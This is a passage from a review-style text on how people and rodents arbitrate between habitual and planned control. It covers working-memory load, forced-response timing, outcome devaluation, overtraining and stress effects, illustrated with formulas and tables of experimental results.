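A simpler analysis, which predicted each choice from the result of the previous trial, found no clear difference between the groups. Held and colleagues' simulations also suggest that the benefit of planning would have been hard to notice. The correlation between w and earnings was only 0.17 even with frequent alternation, and 0.04 with frequent repetition. The first group may have learned that planning was worthwhile, or it may just have had more practice applying knowledge from one pair of ships to the other. The results are therefore only tentative evidence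 that people learn the value of planning itself.

### Deciding whether to think

One objection to cost-benefit arbitration is that working out whether a decision deserves more thought also takes thought. If the brain must first decide whether that calculation is worthwhile, it needs a further calculation, and so on, which Boureau and colleagues call infinite regress. Even one extra calculation could defeat the purpose of arbitration if it took as much effort as planning.

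The arbitrator can avoid the regress if it uses information that is already available. Lee and colleagues' rule uses prediction errors that the brain needs for learning anyway. Keramati and colleagues estimate the gain from deliberation using only the cached values and their uncertainty, without running the planner. This takes little computation, but it leaves out the planner's information. If a person learns that a familiar road is closed, the cached values don't change, so the expected gain from planning stays the same even though planning has become much more useful.

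Boureau and colleagues suggest an even rougher estimate:

net benefit of control ≈ controllability − average reward

Controllability is how much choices affect rewards. One way to measure it is to compare what the best action earns with what a random one earns. If the best action earns 1 and a random one earns 0.9, planning can gain at most about 0.1, but if the random one earns only 0.2, planning can gain up to 0.8. An animal could learn both controllability and the average reward from experience and use them for many decisions.

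The average reward can be a poor guide to the value of time when someone knows what else they could be doing. In a study by Zalabak, Bustamante and Kool, *Model-based planning in structured foraging environments* (2026), people collected coins from a treasure chest that gave fewer each time, and had to decide when to sail to another island. They left earlier when they expected more from the other islands, and this tendency was stronger in people who planned more when choosing a boat. Estimating the value of time more accurately may therefore require some planning.

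In Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2018), in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, the brain learns how well each strategy pays in a given task. It keeps a running average of the rewards each has earned and subtracts a cost from the average for planning. The ordinary model-free rule could do this:

V(planning) ← V(planning) + α[r − V(planning)]

A second stored value would do the same for the model-free strategy. The brain could then choose a strategy by comparing the two values, which would end the regress. Given the predicted earnings from the 2016 experiment, planning would be worthwhile in the new task if it cost less than 1.25 − 0.58 = 0.67 points per trial. In the original task, almost any cost would make planning a waste of effort.

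Yet people still plan to some extent in the original task. Kool and colleagues suggested in 2016 that people may bring expectations from everyday life, where planning usually helps, or may assume they should use the task's structure because the experimenters taught it to them. People also adjust how much they plan to the stakes of each trial, so a single stored value for each strategy is not enough. The brain would need separate values for high and low stakes, or a way to scale the benefit of planning with the stakes.

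If an arbitrator relies on stored values, those values could also go out of date, as in any cache. If a rat has earned food for weeks by habitually pressing a lever, the habitual strategy will have a high stored value. Making the food unpleasant away from the lever would not lower that value, so the rat would have no reason to start planning until its habit had begun to fail.

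## Do habits take over when time or attention runs short?

Planning takes time and working memory, so any rule that weighs its benefits against its demands, like the speed-accuracy rule of 2011, predicts that people will plan less when time or working memory runs short. If their choices then look more habitual, there are three possible reasons. The habit may be stronger, so that it prevails even over a finished plan. Planning may be weaker, so that an unchanged habit has relatively more influence. Or the person may have to act before the plan is complete, when only the habitual response is ready.

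### Planning with a second task

In *The Curse of Planning*, Otto, Gershman and colleagues (2013) gave people a second task to do during the two-step task. Two digits of different sizes appeared briefly above the first pair of pictures. After the trial's result, people saw the word "SIZE" or "VALUE". They had to indicate which side had shown the physically larger digit if the word was "SIZE", or the higher number if it was "VALUE". The higher number was usually the physically smaller digit, so people had to keep both features in mind while they chose.

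People relied more on the model-free strategy when they had to do a second task at the same time. How much they relied on it changed from trial to trial with the load, and response times reflected how much computation the strategy in use required.

Economides, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2015), in *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training*, used the same pair of tasks to test whether planning always needs this much attention or only when a task is new. One group of 22 people practised for three days, with the digits on a third of the trials. Another 23 people did only the two-step task for two days and saw the digits for the first time on the third day.

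Remembering the digits lowered w, the weight of planning, by 0.12 in the beginners (p = 0.01). It had no detectable effect on the people with two days' practice, although they had never done both tasks at once. They also kept track of the digits, answering 83 per cent of the questions about them correctly, compared with 82 per cent for the beginners. In the group that practised with the digits throughout, w rose by 0.32 under load and 0.11 without load between the first and third days, which was more than enough to close the original gap.

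The fall in w seems to reflect weaker planning more than stronger caching. On the first day, the second task reduced the model-based effect of the previous two trials on people's choices but did not increase the model-free effect. Economides and colleagues could not detect a model-free effect under load, although it did not differ significantly from the effect on trials without digits.

Practice did not remove every effect of the second task. Trained people still gave less weight to the latest rewards and chose less consistently when they had to remember digits. The researchers excluded 16 people who scored below 70 per cent on the digit questions on any day, so the results describe people who could manage both tasks.

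It is also unclear how the practised participants made their choices. They may have planned more efficiently, or worked out the best next choice at the end of each trial and stored the answer. Economides and colleagues acknowledge that the participants may instead have learned a rule such as "after a rare transition, credit the other picture", much like the sophisticated habits that Akam and colleagues simulated. Using a stored answer or a fixed rule would need little attention when choosing, yet the choices would still look planned.

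This result is compatible with the idea that practice makes actions habitual. A rat in a lever-pressing experiment repeats one action for one food. These people practised a task in which the transitions stayed fixed but the rewards kept changing, so no single choice stayed good long enough to be worth repeating automatically.

### Forcing a response before the plan is ready

A second task shows that planning can weaken, but it doesn't show which response is ready first. To find that out, experimenters have to control when people respond. Otherwise, people can wait until they are sure, and any habitual response they prepared in the meantime never appears.

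Hardwick, Forrence and colleagues (2019), in *Time-dependent competition between goal-directed and habitual response preparation*, used the forced-response method to prevent this. On each trial, people heard four tones, 400 milliseconds apart, and had to press a key exactly on the fourth. The symbol that told them which key to press appeared at a random moment up to 1,200 milliseconds before the fourth tone. The time between the symbol and that tone was their preparation time. When preparation time was very short, they could only guess among the four keys, and they were right a quarter of the time.

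The 22 participants learned which key went with each of four unfamiliar letters. In one condition they practised for 4,000 trials over four days, and in the other, which used different letters, only until they knew the keys. The researchers then swapped the keys for two of the four letters. When people could take their time, they learned the new pairings in about 40 trials in either condition, so four days of practice seemed to have left no habit.

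In the forced responses, however, people often pressed the old key after four days of practice if they had between about 300 and 600 milliseconds to prepare. They did so less and less as they got more time. After minimal practice, they never pressed it more often than they would have by guessing. In the first 300 milliseconds after people became able to respond accurately, the probability of pressing the old key was 0.25 higher after four days of practice than after minimal practice. In the next 300 milliseconds, the difference was only 0.07.

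#### Telling the three explanations apart

Hardwick and colleagues explain these results with a model in which each response becomes ready at its own time, which varies from trial to trial. The old response is usually ready first. The new one replaces it when it becomes ready, and the person makes whichever response is ready when the fourth tone sounds. Leaving out guesses and slips of the finger, this gives:

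P(old response) = H(t) × [1 − ρ × G(t)]

H(t) is the probability that the old response is ready by time t, and G(t) is the probability that the new one is. ρ is the probability that the new response, once ready, replaces the old one.

The table applies this formula to invented numbers. In the first row, the old response is ready by 400 milliseconds on 60 per cent of trials and the new one on 20 per cent, so the probability of the old response is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Each of the other rows makes one change.

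| Case | 400 ms to prepare | 900 ms | 1,500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Old response ready sooner | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0 |
| New response ready later (weaker planning) | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Old response harder to replace (stronger habit) | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

All three changes produce more old responses at 400 milliseconds, so a test with a single short deadline could not separate them, but longer preparation times can. If the habit is only ready sooner, the errors disappear once the person has had time to prepare the new response, whereas a habit that is hard to replace causes errors however long the person waits.

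By this standard, most of the habit that people formed in four days appeared only when they had little time to respond. But even with ample time, 900 to 1,200 milliseconds, they pressed the old key more often than they did after minimal practice, so the new response sometimes failed to replace the old one.

#### Twenty days of practice

Another 14 people practised for 20 days, or 20,000 trials. Under forced responding, their probability of pressing the old key in the first 300 milliseconds was 0.10 higher than the four-day group's, and in the next 300 it was practically the same. They had also become about 48 milliseconds faster at preparing the practised responses. The model fitted to the four-day group closely predicted the rise in old responses when the researchers added this extra speed. They concluded that long practice had probably made the habit ready sooner, and that they did not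 need to assume it had become stronger.

That conclusion is reasonable but uncertain. An earlier habit has a longer head start only if the new response does not speed up by as much. The new response was also nearly 50 milliseconds faster in the 20-day group, although this difference was not significant (p = 0.08), and it lagged behind the practised responses by about 155 milliseconds in both groups. The extra errors might therefore have another cause, such as the brain preparing the habit on more trials. When Hardwick and colleagues tested their method, they found it difficult to distinguish a habit prepared on only some trials from one prepared on every trial.

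Long practice also changed what people did without a deadline. The 20-day group needed an average of 76 trials to learn the new rule, partly because they kept pressing the old keys, and these errors were unusually fast. They had spent a month trying to respond as quickly as possible and apparently kept doing so. People who are used to hurrying can therefore leave themselves too little time to prepare, even when they have no deadline.

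The time needed to prepare a goal-directed response also varies. *Reward accelerates the preparation of goal-directed actions* (2021) used forced responses in two experiments and found that people prepared goal-directed responses faster when there was a prospect of reward. This could be one reason people's choices look more planned when the stakes are high.

#### Without a deadline

Oh and Collins (2025), in *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits*, found a similar order of events when people chose when to respond. Participants moved a figure through a small maze, pressing a different key at each place. One group of 44 trained for 200 trials and another of 48 for 600. Both groups then learned a second set of rules, with two of the keys swapped, for a figure of another colour. In the test, the figure switched unpredictably between the two colours, and people could correct themselves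 as often as they liked within three seconds.

Between about 0.5 and 1.5 seconds, the people with longer training made more errors that would have been correct under the original rules. By 2 to 3 seconds, this difference had largely disappeared. Both groups ended up about equally accurate, so the longer training had not impaired knowledge of the new rules. The habits appeared in people's first attempts, which they then corrected.

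This effect was less reliable when Oh and Collins removed features meant to make people relax their control, such as switching between rules. Even when a habit is ready first, it affects behaviour only if the person does not wait.

### The same training, two different tests

These experiments all changed the correct key but kept the reward the same. Outcome devaluation instead changes the reward's value. Longer training has repeatedly failed to make people less sensitive to devaluation in ordinary versions of this test, and a lack of time pressure might explain why. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes work by Luque and colleagues in which people responded more slowly when an outcome had lost its value, even when they responded correctly. This slowing increased with training, but only under time pressure.

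In *Does time pressure reveal habits?*, Rafei, Suddell and colleagues (2026) compared the two tests directly. Participants played a character called Sam, who enjoyed meeting people and being in nature. On each trial, they saw one of four coloured buildings and chose whether to telephone it or cycle to it. The right choice earned points and a picture of either a face or a landscape, depending on the building. Participants trained for 1,440 trials over six days and chose correctly about 96 per cent of the time.

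On the seventh day, 28 people learned that two of the buildings now required the other response. A separate group of 29 learned that Sam was bored with one of the two outcomes, and that they should not respond to the buildings that led to it. Both groups then did 360 forced-response trials, with 0.2 to 1.4 seconds to prepare each response.

#### When the rule changed

With 0.2 to 0.5 seconds to prepare, the group with the new rule responded correctly on 89 per cent of trials with unchanged buildings and 64 per cent with changed ones. Old responses to the changed buildings fell by 19 percentage points when people had 0.5 to 0.8 seconds, and by 28 points when they had 1.1 to 1.4 seconds. This repeats Hardwick and colleagues' finding with different materials and only two possible responses.

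#### When the outcome lost its value

In the devaluation group, however, the trained response to buildings with an unwanted outcome became slightly more common with more time, rising by 4 to 7 percentage points. It had been expected to fall. Much of the rise came from two people who did the opposite of what the instructions asked. Without them, only the 3-point increase at 0.8 to 1.1 seconds remained significant, and there was still no sign of a fall.

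Part of the explanation is that people held back when they were rushed. With the least time, they made no response on about 83 per cent of trials with an unwanted outcome, but they also failed to respond on 21.5 per cent of trials with a wanted one. Holding back is the correct response to an unwanted outcome, so this general caution would hide any habit. Rafei and colleagues corrected for it with an index:

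Habit Index = 1 − [P(response | wanted outcome) − P(response | unwanted outcome)]

Someone who responds on 80 per cent of trials when the outcome is wanted and 20 per cent when it is unwanted scores 1 − (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.4, while someone who ignores the outcome scores 1. For the other group, the researchers calculated a similar index from correct responses to unchanged buildings and old responses to changed ones.

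| Preparation time | Index after a change of rule | Index after devaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.5 seconds | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.5–0.8 seconds | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| 0.8–1.1 seconds | 0.11 | 0.34 |
| 1.1–1.4 seconds | 0.10 | 0.32 |

With more time to prepare, the index fell in both groups, but the total fall was about seven times larger after a change of rule than after devaluation. Rafei and colleagues interpret the small fall after devaluation as a modest decrease in habit. Their other figures suggest that nearly all of it came from people responding more often for what they wanted. Between the shortest and longest preparation times, failures to respond for a wanted outcome fell by 6 points, while people withheld responses for an unwanted outcome about as often at both.

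The same figures help to explain why trained responses became more common. Total responses for unwanted outcomes stayed about the same, but wrong-key presses fell by about 5 points. With more time, people who responded were more likely to recognise the building and press the key they had learned for it.

#### Are both effects habits?

After a change of rule, a person has to respond, so the test shows which response they have prepared. After devaluation, they have to decide whether to respond at all, so someone could automatically prepare the trained response to a building and still pass the test by not carrying it out. Rafei and colleagues also cite work by Martínez-López and colleagues, who measured both old responses after a change of rule and slowing after devaluation in the same people and found no correlation.

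When people make an old response under time pressure, it is good evidence that they have linked a stimulus to a movement. It does not show that they would keep working for something they no longer want, because the value of the outcome has not changed. A response for a devalued outcome could show that, but in this experiment it may have had other causes. People's knowledge of which building led to which picture fell from 93 per cent at the start to 79 per cent after training. Although the researchers refreshed this knowledge before the test, those who had remembered less discriminated less between wanted and unwanted outcomes. Some people may have aimed for points all along and paid little attention to the pictures. The researchers also did not check whether telling people that Sam was bored had made them value the picture less.

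"Habit" therefore refers to two different findings. In one, people prepare a movement but usually replace it within a second. In the other, they fail to use an outcome's current value. More time did little to correct this failure here, and it may have come from poor knowledge or a misunderstood instruction.

Neither result shows what six days of training added, because no group had minimal practice. With only two keys, a random guess matches the old response half the time, so some early errors after the rule changed were probably guesses. The two tests used separately recruited groups, so the comparison between them is less certain than the changes within each group.

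### Using a habit when it helps

A fast habit is an advantage when it produces the right response. In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can, within 600 milliseconds, use a habit when it suits their goal and restrain it when it does not.

On most trials, a target appeared in one of four positions, and 60 participants pressed the matching key. In half of the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions, which the participants had not been told about. On 15 per cent of trials, two targets appeared at once and participants chose between them. Choosing one was rewarded 80 per cent of the time and choosing the other 20 per cent, and participants knew which positions were better. In the sequence blocks, the target at the next position in the sequence was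 sometimes the better one and sometimes the worse one.

People learned the sequence, since they responded about 10 milliseconds faster when the targets followed it. Compared with blocks without a sequence, they also chose the better target more often when it came next in the sequence, and less often when the worse one came next. So the habit still led to some poor choices in the group as a whole, but it did not take over. People chose the better target in 85 per cent of all trials with two targets.

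Wagner and colleagues used computational models to test whether people restrained the habit when it conflicted with their goal. They measured each key's habit strength by how often a person had pressed it after the same two previous presses. If someone had pressed the third key 90 of the 100 times they had just pressed the first and then the second, the third key's habit strength would be 0.9. In this study, models that included this measure predicted choices better than models without it, which is evidence that the habit itself became stronger with repetition.

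One version of the model also let the habit's influence drop when the habit favoured the worse target. This version fit the choices of 30 of the 60 participants clearly better and those of 7 clearly worse, and the evidence for the other 23 was inconclusive. Over the whole group, its advantage was small compared with the uncertainty. So about half of the participants seem to have restrained the habit when it was unhelpful. On the second day, their choices depended less on the learned rewards than other participants' choices did, so they were not the most goal-directed.

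Response times suggest how this may have worked. In a model where people gather evidence until it reaches a threshold, they started closer to the better target when it was next in the sequence, as if they had begun to prepare for it before it appeared. When the worse target was next, they had no head start toward either target, and evidence for the better one built up more slowly. Wagner and colleagues interpret this slowing as a sign that people were restraining the habit. But the habit itself might have caused the slowing by interfering with the better choice, even if people weren't trying to restrain it.

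These results do not fit a simple account in which people in a hurry always make whichever response is ready first. People could predict the next step of the sequence and knew which positions brought high rewards, so they could do some of the choosing before the targets appeared. A deadline reduces planning time only if people cannot start planning until they see the targets.

### Planning part of the way

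So far, the habit and the plan have been rivals for a single response. When a decision involves several steps, a person can also plan the first few and rely on cached values for the rest. Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, call this "plan-until-habit". The value of an action is the reward expected over the steps the person plans, plus the cached value of the place where the planning stops. For a plan one step deep, this gives:

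Q(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × [R(s′) + max Q_cached(s′, a′)]

Planning can vary in depth from zero steps, which is pure caching, to the full sequence, which is pure planning. Someone short of time can therefore plan fewer steps ahead without giving up planning altogether.

#### How depth changes a choice

Keramati and colleagues tested this with a three-step version of the two-step task. The first choice works as before and leads to a pink or a blue screen. Each option on those screens leads to one final picture 70 per cent of the time and to another 30 per cent of the time. The final pictures commonly reached from one screen are rarely reached from the other. One of the four final pictures holds a reward, which stays there for about five trials and then moves.

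Suppose someone chooses A and reaches the pink screen, as usual. Their second choice then leads by a rare transition to picture 3, where they find a reward worth 1. From the pink screen, the best option reaches picture 3 only 30 per cent of the time, but an option on the blue screen reaches it 70 per cent of the time. A person who plans all the way to the reward would value the two first choices as follows:

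Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

Q(B) = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58

They should therefore switch to B. Now suppose they have time to plan only as far as the second screen. If all cached values began at 0 and the learning rate is 0.5, the option they just took on the pink screen has a cached value of 0.5, and the options on the blue screen are still at 0:

Q(A) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.35

Q(B) = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.15

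They should now repeat A. The shallower plan uses the right probabilities for the first step, but the cached value doesn't record that the second step succeeded by a fluke.

Other combinations of common and rare transitions distinguish the one-step plan from pure caching. The table shows the best next choice at each planning depth after someone chooses A and wins.

| First transition | Second transition | No planning | One step, then cached values | Full planning |
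|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Common | A | A | A |
| Common | Rare | A | A | B |
| Rare | Common | A | B | B |
| Rare | Rare | A | B | A |

#### What people did with less time

Fifteen people had 2 seconds for each response, and another 15 had 700 milliseconds. The group with more time showed a stronger pattern of full planning after wins (p = 0.011) and after trials without a reward (p = 0.027). The group with less time showed a stronger one-step pattern after wins (p = 0.034), but not after trials without a reward (p = 0.9).

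The hurried participants' choices followed the one-step pattern, which requires a cached value at the point where planning stops. If they had simply stopped planning early and ignored everything beyond that point, they would have valued A and B equally and chosen between them at random, because there is never a reward at the first step.

The groups were small, and the hurried group had more practice, with 500 trials compared with 350 for the other group. The experiment also doesn't show why the hurried group made shallower plans. They may have run out of time partway through planning, or they may have learned that deep planning was not feasible and stopped attempting it. Forcing people to respond after many different preparation times could help separate these explanations.

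Under time pressure, cached values had more influence because people consulted them sooner, not necessarily because the values became stronger. At the second screen, where only one step remained to plan, the estimated weight of pure caching was 0.37 in the group given 2 seconds to choose and 0.59 in the group given 700 milliseconds. People who relied more on caching there also tended to make shallower plans at the start. For the first choice, however, the models that best fitted each group combined full planning with one-step planning and left out pure caching. Keramati and colleagues found that even with 700 milliseconds, people used cached values to complete a plan rather than replace it.

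## Do long practice and stress make actions habitual?

People in a hurry may act out of habit because they haven't finished planning. But after long training, rats in a devaluation test often keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want, even when they have plenty of time. Chronic stress can make mice do the same after very little training. Both effects are much harder to produce in people.

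### Long practice in rats and mice

Paget-Blanc, Cavaccini and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral inflexibility through overtraining is mediated by reduced mGluR1/5 signaling capacity*, trained male mice to poke their noses into a hole for food. Nine mice with short training poked 6.0 times a minute when they wanted the food and 2.2 times a minute after eating their fill of it. Eight mice with long training showed no significant difference between these conditions (4.1 and 5.5 pokes a minute, respectively). In an omission test, which rewards mice for not poking, other mice with short training slowed from 9.4 to 5.2 pokes a minute, while those with long training hardly changed (10.8 and 10.4).

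The researchers traced this inflexibility to a type of glutamate receptor in the dorsolateral striatum. When the rule changed, a chemical marker of signalling through these receptors rose by more than half in briefly trained mice, but not in overtrained mice. Preventing overstimulation of the receptors kept overtrained mice sensitive to the rule change, so the weaker signalling probably helps cause the inflexibility.

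Interval schedules, in which a press brings food only after a wait, also make animals less sensitive to devaluation than ratio schedules, in which food depends on the number of presses. Suppose a mouse doubles its pressing from 10 to 20 evenly spaced presses a minute. On a ratio schedule where one press in ten brings food on average, its earnings double from 1 to 2 pellets a minute. On an interval schedule with a wait of about 30 seconds after each pellet, they rise only from about 1.8 to 1.9. The mouse on the interval schedule therefore has little chance to notice that pressing more brings more food.

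### Long practice in people

For years, the only evidence that long training has this effect in people came from a 2009 experiment by Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty. Their participants lay in a brain scanner and pressed keys to earn M&Ms or corn chips, with a different picture on the screen for each snack. Sixteen people trained for one day and 15 for three days. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In the final test, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group kept pressing for it.

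De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, describe five attempts to make people's actions habitual, including two close replications. In the first two experiments, people pressed a pedal to avoid something unpleasant, and the researchers devalued the response by disconnecting an electrode or removing an earphone.

| What people worked for | People | Training compared | Did longer training weaken the effect of devaluation? |
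|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding electric shocks | 74 | 2 or 33 trials per signal | No (p = 0.19) |
| Avoiding loud noises | 72 | 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal | No (p = 0.062) |
| Coins, with one second to respond in the test | 43 | 32 or 160 trials per picture | No (p = 0.21) |
| M&Ms or corn chips (New York) | 64 | 1 or 3 days | No (p > 0.3) |
| M&Ms or popcorn (Amsterdam) | 51 | 1 or 3 days | No (p > 0.3) |

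The noise experiment came closest to showing an effect, but the people with the most training were about as sensitive to devaluation as those with the least. In each of the last three experiments, the data were about four times more likely if training made no difference than if it did. Too little repetition doesn't explain the lack of an effect, since in New York the three-day group pressed about 8,600 times on average, compared with about 1,900 times for the one-day group.

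De Wit and colleagues suggest that the timing of an instruction might explain the different results. In the 2009 study, participants heard only on the first day that they could stop pressing if they didn't want more of a snack. The one-day group took the test that same day, but the three-day group took it two days later. In the replications, people heard the instruction every day. The noise and stress of the scanner might also have encouraged habits in 2009.

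Later replications make the scanner a less likely explanation. *The evaluation of devaluation* reports that Gera and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in a scanner and found no effect of training. A 2022 study by Pool and colleagues across several laboratories had also found none. But in both studies, most people hardly changed their responding after devaluation, even with only one day of training. Both teams concluded that the task produces habits so quickly that further training adds little.

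#### Did people still want the food?

*The evaluation of devaluation*, published in July 2026, offers the alternative explanation that many of these people still wanted the food. They knew nobody would make them eat what they earned, and they might have hoped to eat it later. Pressing for a snack they still wanted would be goal-directed.

To test this, the researchers gave 107 students in Málaga a version of the task with money instead of food. Pressing one key earned diamonds and pressing another earned gold bars, both of which added to a cash payment. After training, the researchers told the students in a message that gold would now reduce the payment. The 55 students with one day of training and the 52 with three days both pressed much less for gold, with no significant difference between the groups (p = 0.166).

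The researchers then used the same kind of analysis as the earlier teams to sort people by how much they adapted:

adaptation = (change in pressing for the valued reward) − (change in pressing for the devalued reward)

A score near 0 is supposed to indicate a habit. This time, 71 of the 107 students fell into the group that adapted strongly, and most of the others adapted somewhat. The proportion who adapted strongly was higher after three days of training (77 per cent) than after one (56 per cent). If the task produced habits within a day, further training should not have made people more flexible.

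The adaptation score also depends too much on how fast someone pressed to begin with. Suppose someone presses for both rewards once every five seconds, then stops pressing for gold. Their score is 0 − (−0.2) = 0.2 presses per second. Someone who cuts their pressing for gold from 4 presses per second to 2 scores 2, although they are still working for something that costs them money. The researchers found that the analysis had labelled some students insensitive even though they never pressed for gold in the test.

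Students who rated gold as less unpleasant after the announcement also adapted less (a correlation of 0.32 between the ratings and the adaptation score). They gave these ratings before the test, so they weren't just justifying what they had done in it. The researchers found similar but weaker correlations in the data from Pool and colleagues (0.20) and Gera and colleagues (0.28).

These correlations support the explanation but leave most of the differences between people unexplained, perhaps partly because a single rating is a crude measure of what someone wants. The new experiment also changed both the reward and the way of devaluing it, and it had no comparison group that ate until full. Being told that gold now costs money may prompt people to think about their goals more than a full stomach does. Even so, experimenters have little reason to call persistent pressing a habit unless they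 have checked that each person stopped wanting the reward.

#### Is the training too short?

Molinero and colleagues could not detect habits by changing the link between the action and the reward, and they point out that some persistence is sensible. If pressing a key at first raises the chance of a coin by 0.6 and later by only 0.3, someone who loses nothing by pressing should keep doing it.

Laboratory training may be too short to form habits. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which people took 18 to 254 days to form an everyday habit, with an average of 66. *Enhanced Avoidance Habits in Relation to History of Early-Life Stress* (2019) reports that five times as many training trials in one session made no difference. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) presents a method for producing habits through longer training. It argues that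 most experiments fit too much practice into too little time, in settings unlike those where people form habits.

People may also form habits in the laboratory but override them when they have time. The clearest effects of long practice in people appear in fast responses, as studies by Oh and Collins and by Hardwick and colleagues found.

### A single stressful experience

Someone may keep working for an unwanted food because they never learned which action brings it, or because they don't use what they learned. The timing of stress can help separate these possibilities, because stress after training can only affect how people use what they have already learned, while stress before training could also affect the learning itself.

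Schwabe and Wolf tested the effects of stress both before learning and after it. In their 2009 experiment, some participants went through a stressful experience before everyone learned which symbols to choose for chocolate milk or orange juice. Participants then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. In the test that followed, stressed people kept choosing the symbol for the drink that matched the food they had just eaten, while unstressed people chose it less. In the 2010 experiment, described in *Stress Effects on Multiple Memory System Interactions* (2015), the stress came after the meal, just before the test. It again made people's choices more habitual, which suggests that stress can stop people from using knowledge they already have.

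In *Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?*, Smeets, Ashton and colleagues (2023) report replications of both experiments, which they preregistered by publishing their plans in advance. They obtained the original materials from Schwabe and tested more people than the original experiments had, 80 in the first replication and 95 in the second. People in the stress groups held a hand in ice-cold water for up to three minutes while an experimenter filmed and criticised them. Their blood pressure and levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose as expected.

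Stressed and unstressed people behaved alike in both replications. But even the unstressed people did not clearly favour the drink that matched the food they hadn't eaten, so they showed no goal-directed control that stress could have weakened. The replications therefore failed to reproduce the original result, but they were not a fair test of whether stress weakens goal-directed control.

In the first replication, the meal had not devalued one drink more than the other. People's hunger fell from 57 to 8 on a 100-point scale, but they still rated the drink that matched their meal above 75 out of 100 for pleasantness, almost as high as the other drink, so they may have had little reason to prefer either. Almost 80 per cent could name the right symbol for every drink, so they had not forgotten which symbol brought which. In the second replication, people did find the matching drink less pleasant,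 but this still did not clearly affect their choices.

Studies using other methods have not found that stress makes actions habitual either. *The evaluation of devaluation* describes a 2023 experiment by Buabang and colleagues, who made a food taste unpleasant instead of feeding people until they were full. Stressed and unstressed people both rejected it. In *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025) trained 129 people across two experiments to win money or avoid losing it, and found no sign that acute stress strengthened habits.

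#### Reading the outcome from brain activity

*Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* (Meier, Staresina and colleagues, 2022) did report an effect of acute stress, but only late in training. The 58 participants did either a mock job interview or an undemanding alternative. They then learned which of two alien tribes would trade for each of two cards. One tribe gave pictures of objects and the other gave pictures of scenes, and one kind of picture was worth more points. In some blocks, one kind of picture became worthless, so trading for it lost points.

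The researchers recorded electrical activity from the scalp and trained a computer program to recognise the patterns produced by objects, scenes and the two tribes. This let them estimate how strongly people's brain activity reflected an expected outcome or a planned response.

By the last devaluation block, stressed people traded for the now-worthless picture more often than unstressed people did if it had been the more valuable kind. Signals of the expected outcome had weakened in the stressed group during training, and signals of the response had become stronger than in the unstressed group. People with a larger change in either signal also behaved more habitually. The two changes were not correlated, so they may reflect separate processes.

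If the outcome signal faded during training, stressed people probably learned what each trade would bring but later used that knowledge less. The response signal is harder to interpret, because a goal-directed person must also prepare a response. Cortisol in the stressed group had returned to the unstressed group's level by the end of the task, so high cortisol at the moment of choice cannot explain the late effect.

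### Two weeks of mild stress

The evidence that chronic stress makes actions habitual is stronger, but most of it comes from rodents. Giovanniello, Paredes and colleagues (2025), in *A dual-pathway architecture for stress to disrupt agency and promote habit*, exposed mice to two mild stressors a day for 14 days, chosen from a list of six: damp bedding, a tilted cage, white noise, light at night, two hours of restraint and brief foot shocks. The stressed mice gained less weight and had more of the stress hormone corticosterone in their blood, but showed no major signs of anxiety or depression.

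Training began 24 hours after the last stressor, so the experiment tested the after-effects of stress. In four sessions, the mice learned to press a lever for food on a ratio schedule, which should favour goal-directed control. Stressed mice learned to press as readily as the others.

Before each test, the mice had 90 minutes to fill up on either the food they had worked for or a different one. The 22 unstressed mice pressed less after filling up on the food they had worked for, but the 25 stressed mice did not. The researchers measured this with an index:

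devaluation index = devalued presses / (valued presses + devalued presses)

A mouse that presses 15 times for a food it wants and 5 times after filling up on it scores 0.25, while a mouse that presses equally often in both cases scores 0.5. The stressed mice scored higher than the unstressed ones (p = 0.005), probably by between 0.05 and 0.24.

The researchers tested contingency degradation in 29 more mice. During training, each press brought food with probability 0.1. For half the mice in each group, food then became just as likely without a press, so ΔP fell from 0.1 to 0. The next day, in a test without food, unstressed mice that had experienced this change pressed less than those that had not, but stressed mice pressed about as much whether or not they had experienced it.

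#### Two pathways from the amygdala

Giovanniello and colleagues suspected that stress promotes habits through the amygdala, because two of its parts respond to stress and send fibres to the dorsomedial striatum. Rats with damage to this part of the striatum cannot use an outcome's value to guide their actions. The basolateral amygdala excites the striatum, and the central amygdala probably inhibits it. The researchers gave the neurons in each pathway a protein that glows when they are active, then recorded the light during training.

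In unstressed mice, the basolateral pathway became active whenever a mouse collected food it had earned, which is when the mouse could learn what its press had produced. This response was missing in stressed mice. The central pathway responded little to food in unstressed mice, but in stressed mice its response grew over the four sessions. Unexpected shocks activated both pathways in both groups, so stress had not simply made the neurons unable to respond.

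To find out whether these changes caused the behaviour, the researchers activated or silenced each pathway during training, usually for a few seconds around each reward. They did neither during the devaluation tests, so any effect had to come from the manipulation during training.

| Mice | What the researchers did during training | Did devaluation reduce pressing later? |
|---|---|---|
| Unstressed | Silenced the basolateral pathway at each reward (11 mice) | No |
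| Stressed | Activated the basolateral pathway at each reward (10 mice) | Yes |
| Stressed | Activated the basolateral pathway with a drug (10 mice) | Yes |
| Stressed | Silenced the central pathway at each reward (9 mice) | Yes |
| Stressed | Silenced the central pathway with a drug (9 mice) | Yes |
| Unstressed, with long training | Silenced the central pathway at each reward (11 mice) | Yes |
| Unstressed | Activated the central pathway at each reward | Yes |
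| One stressor a day | Activated the central pathway at each reward (12 mice) | No |

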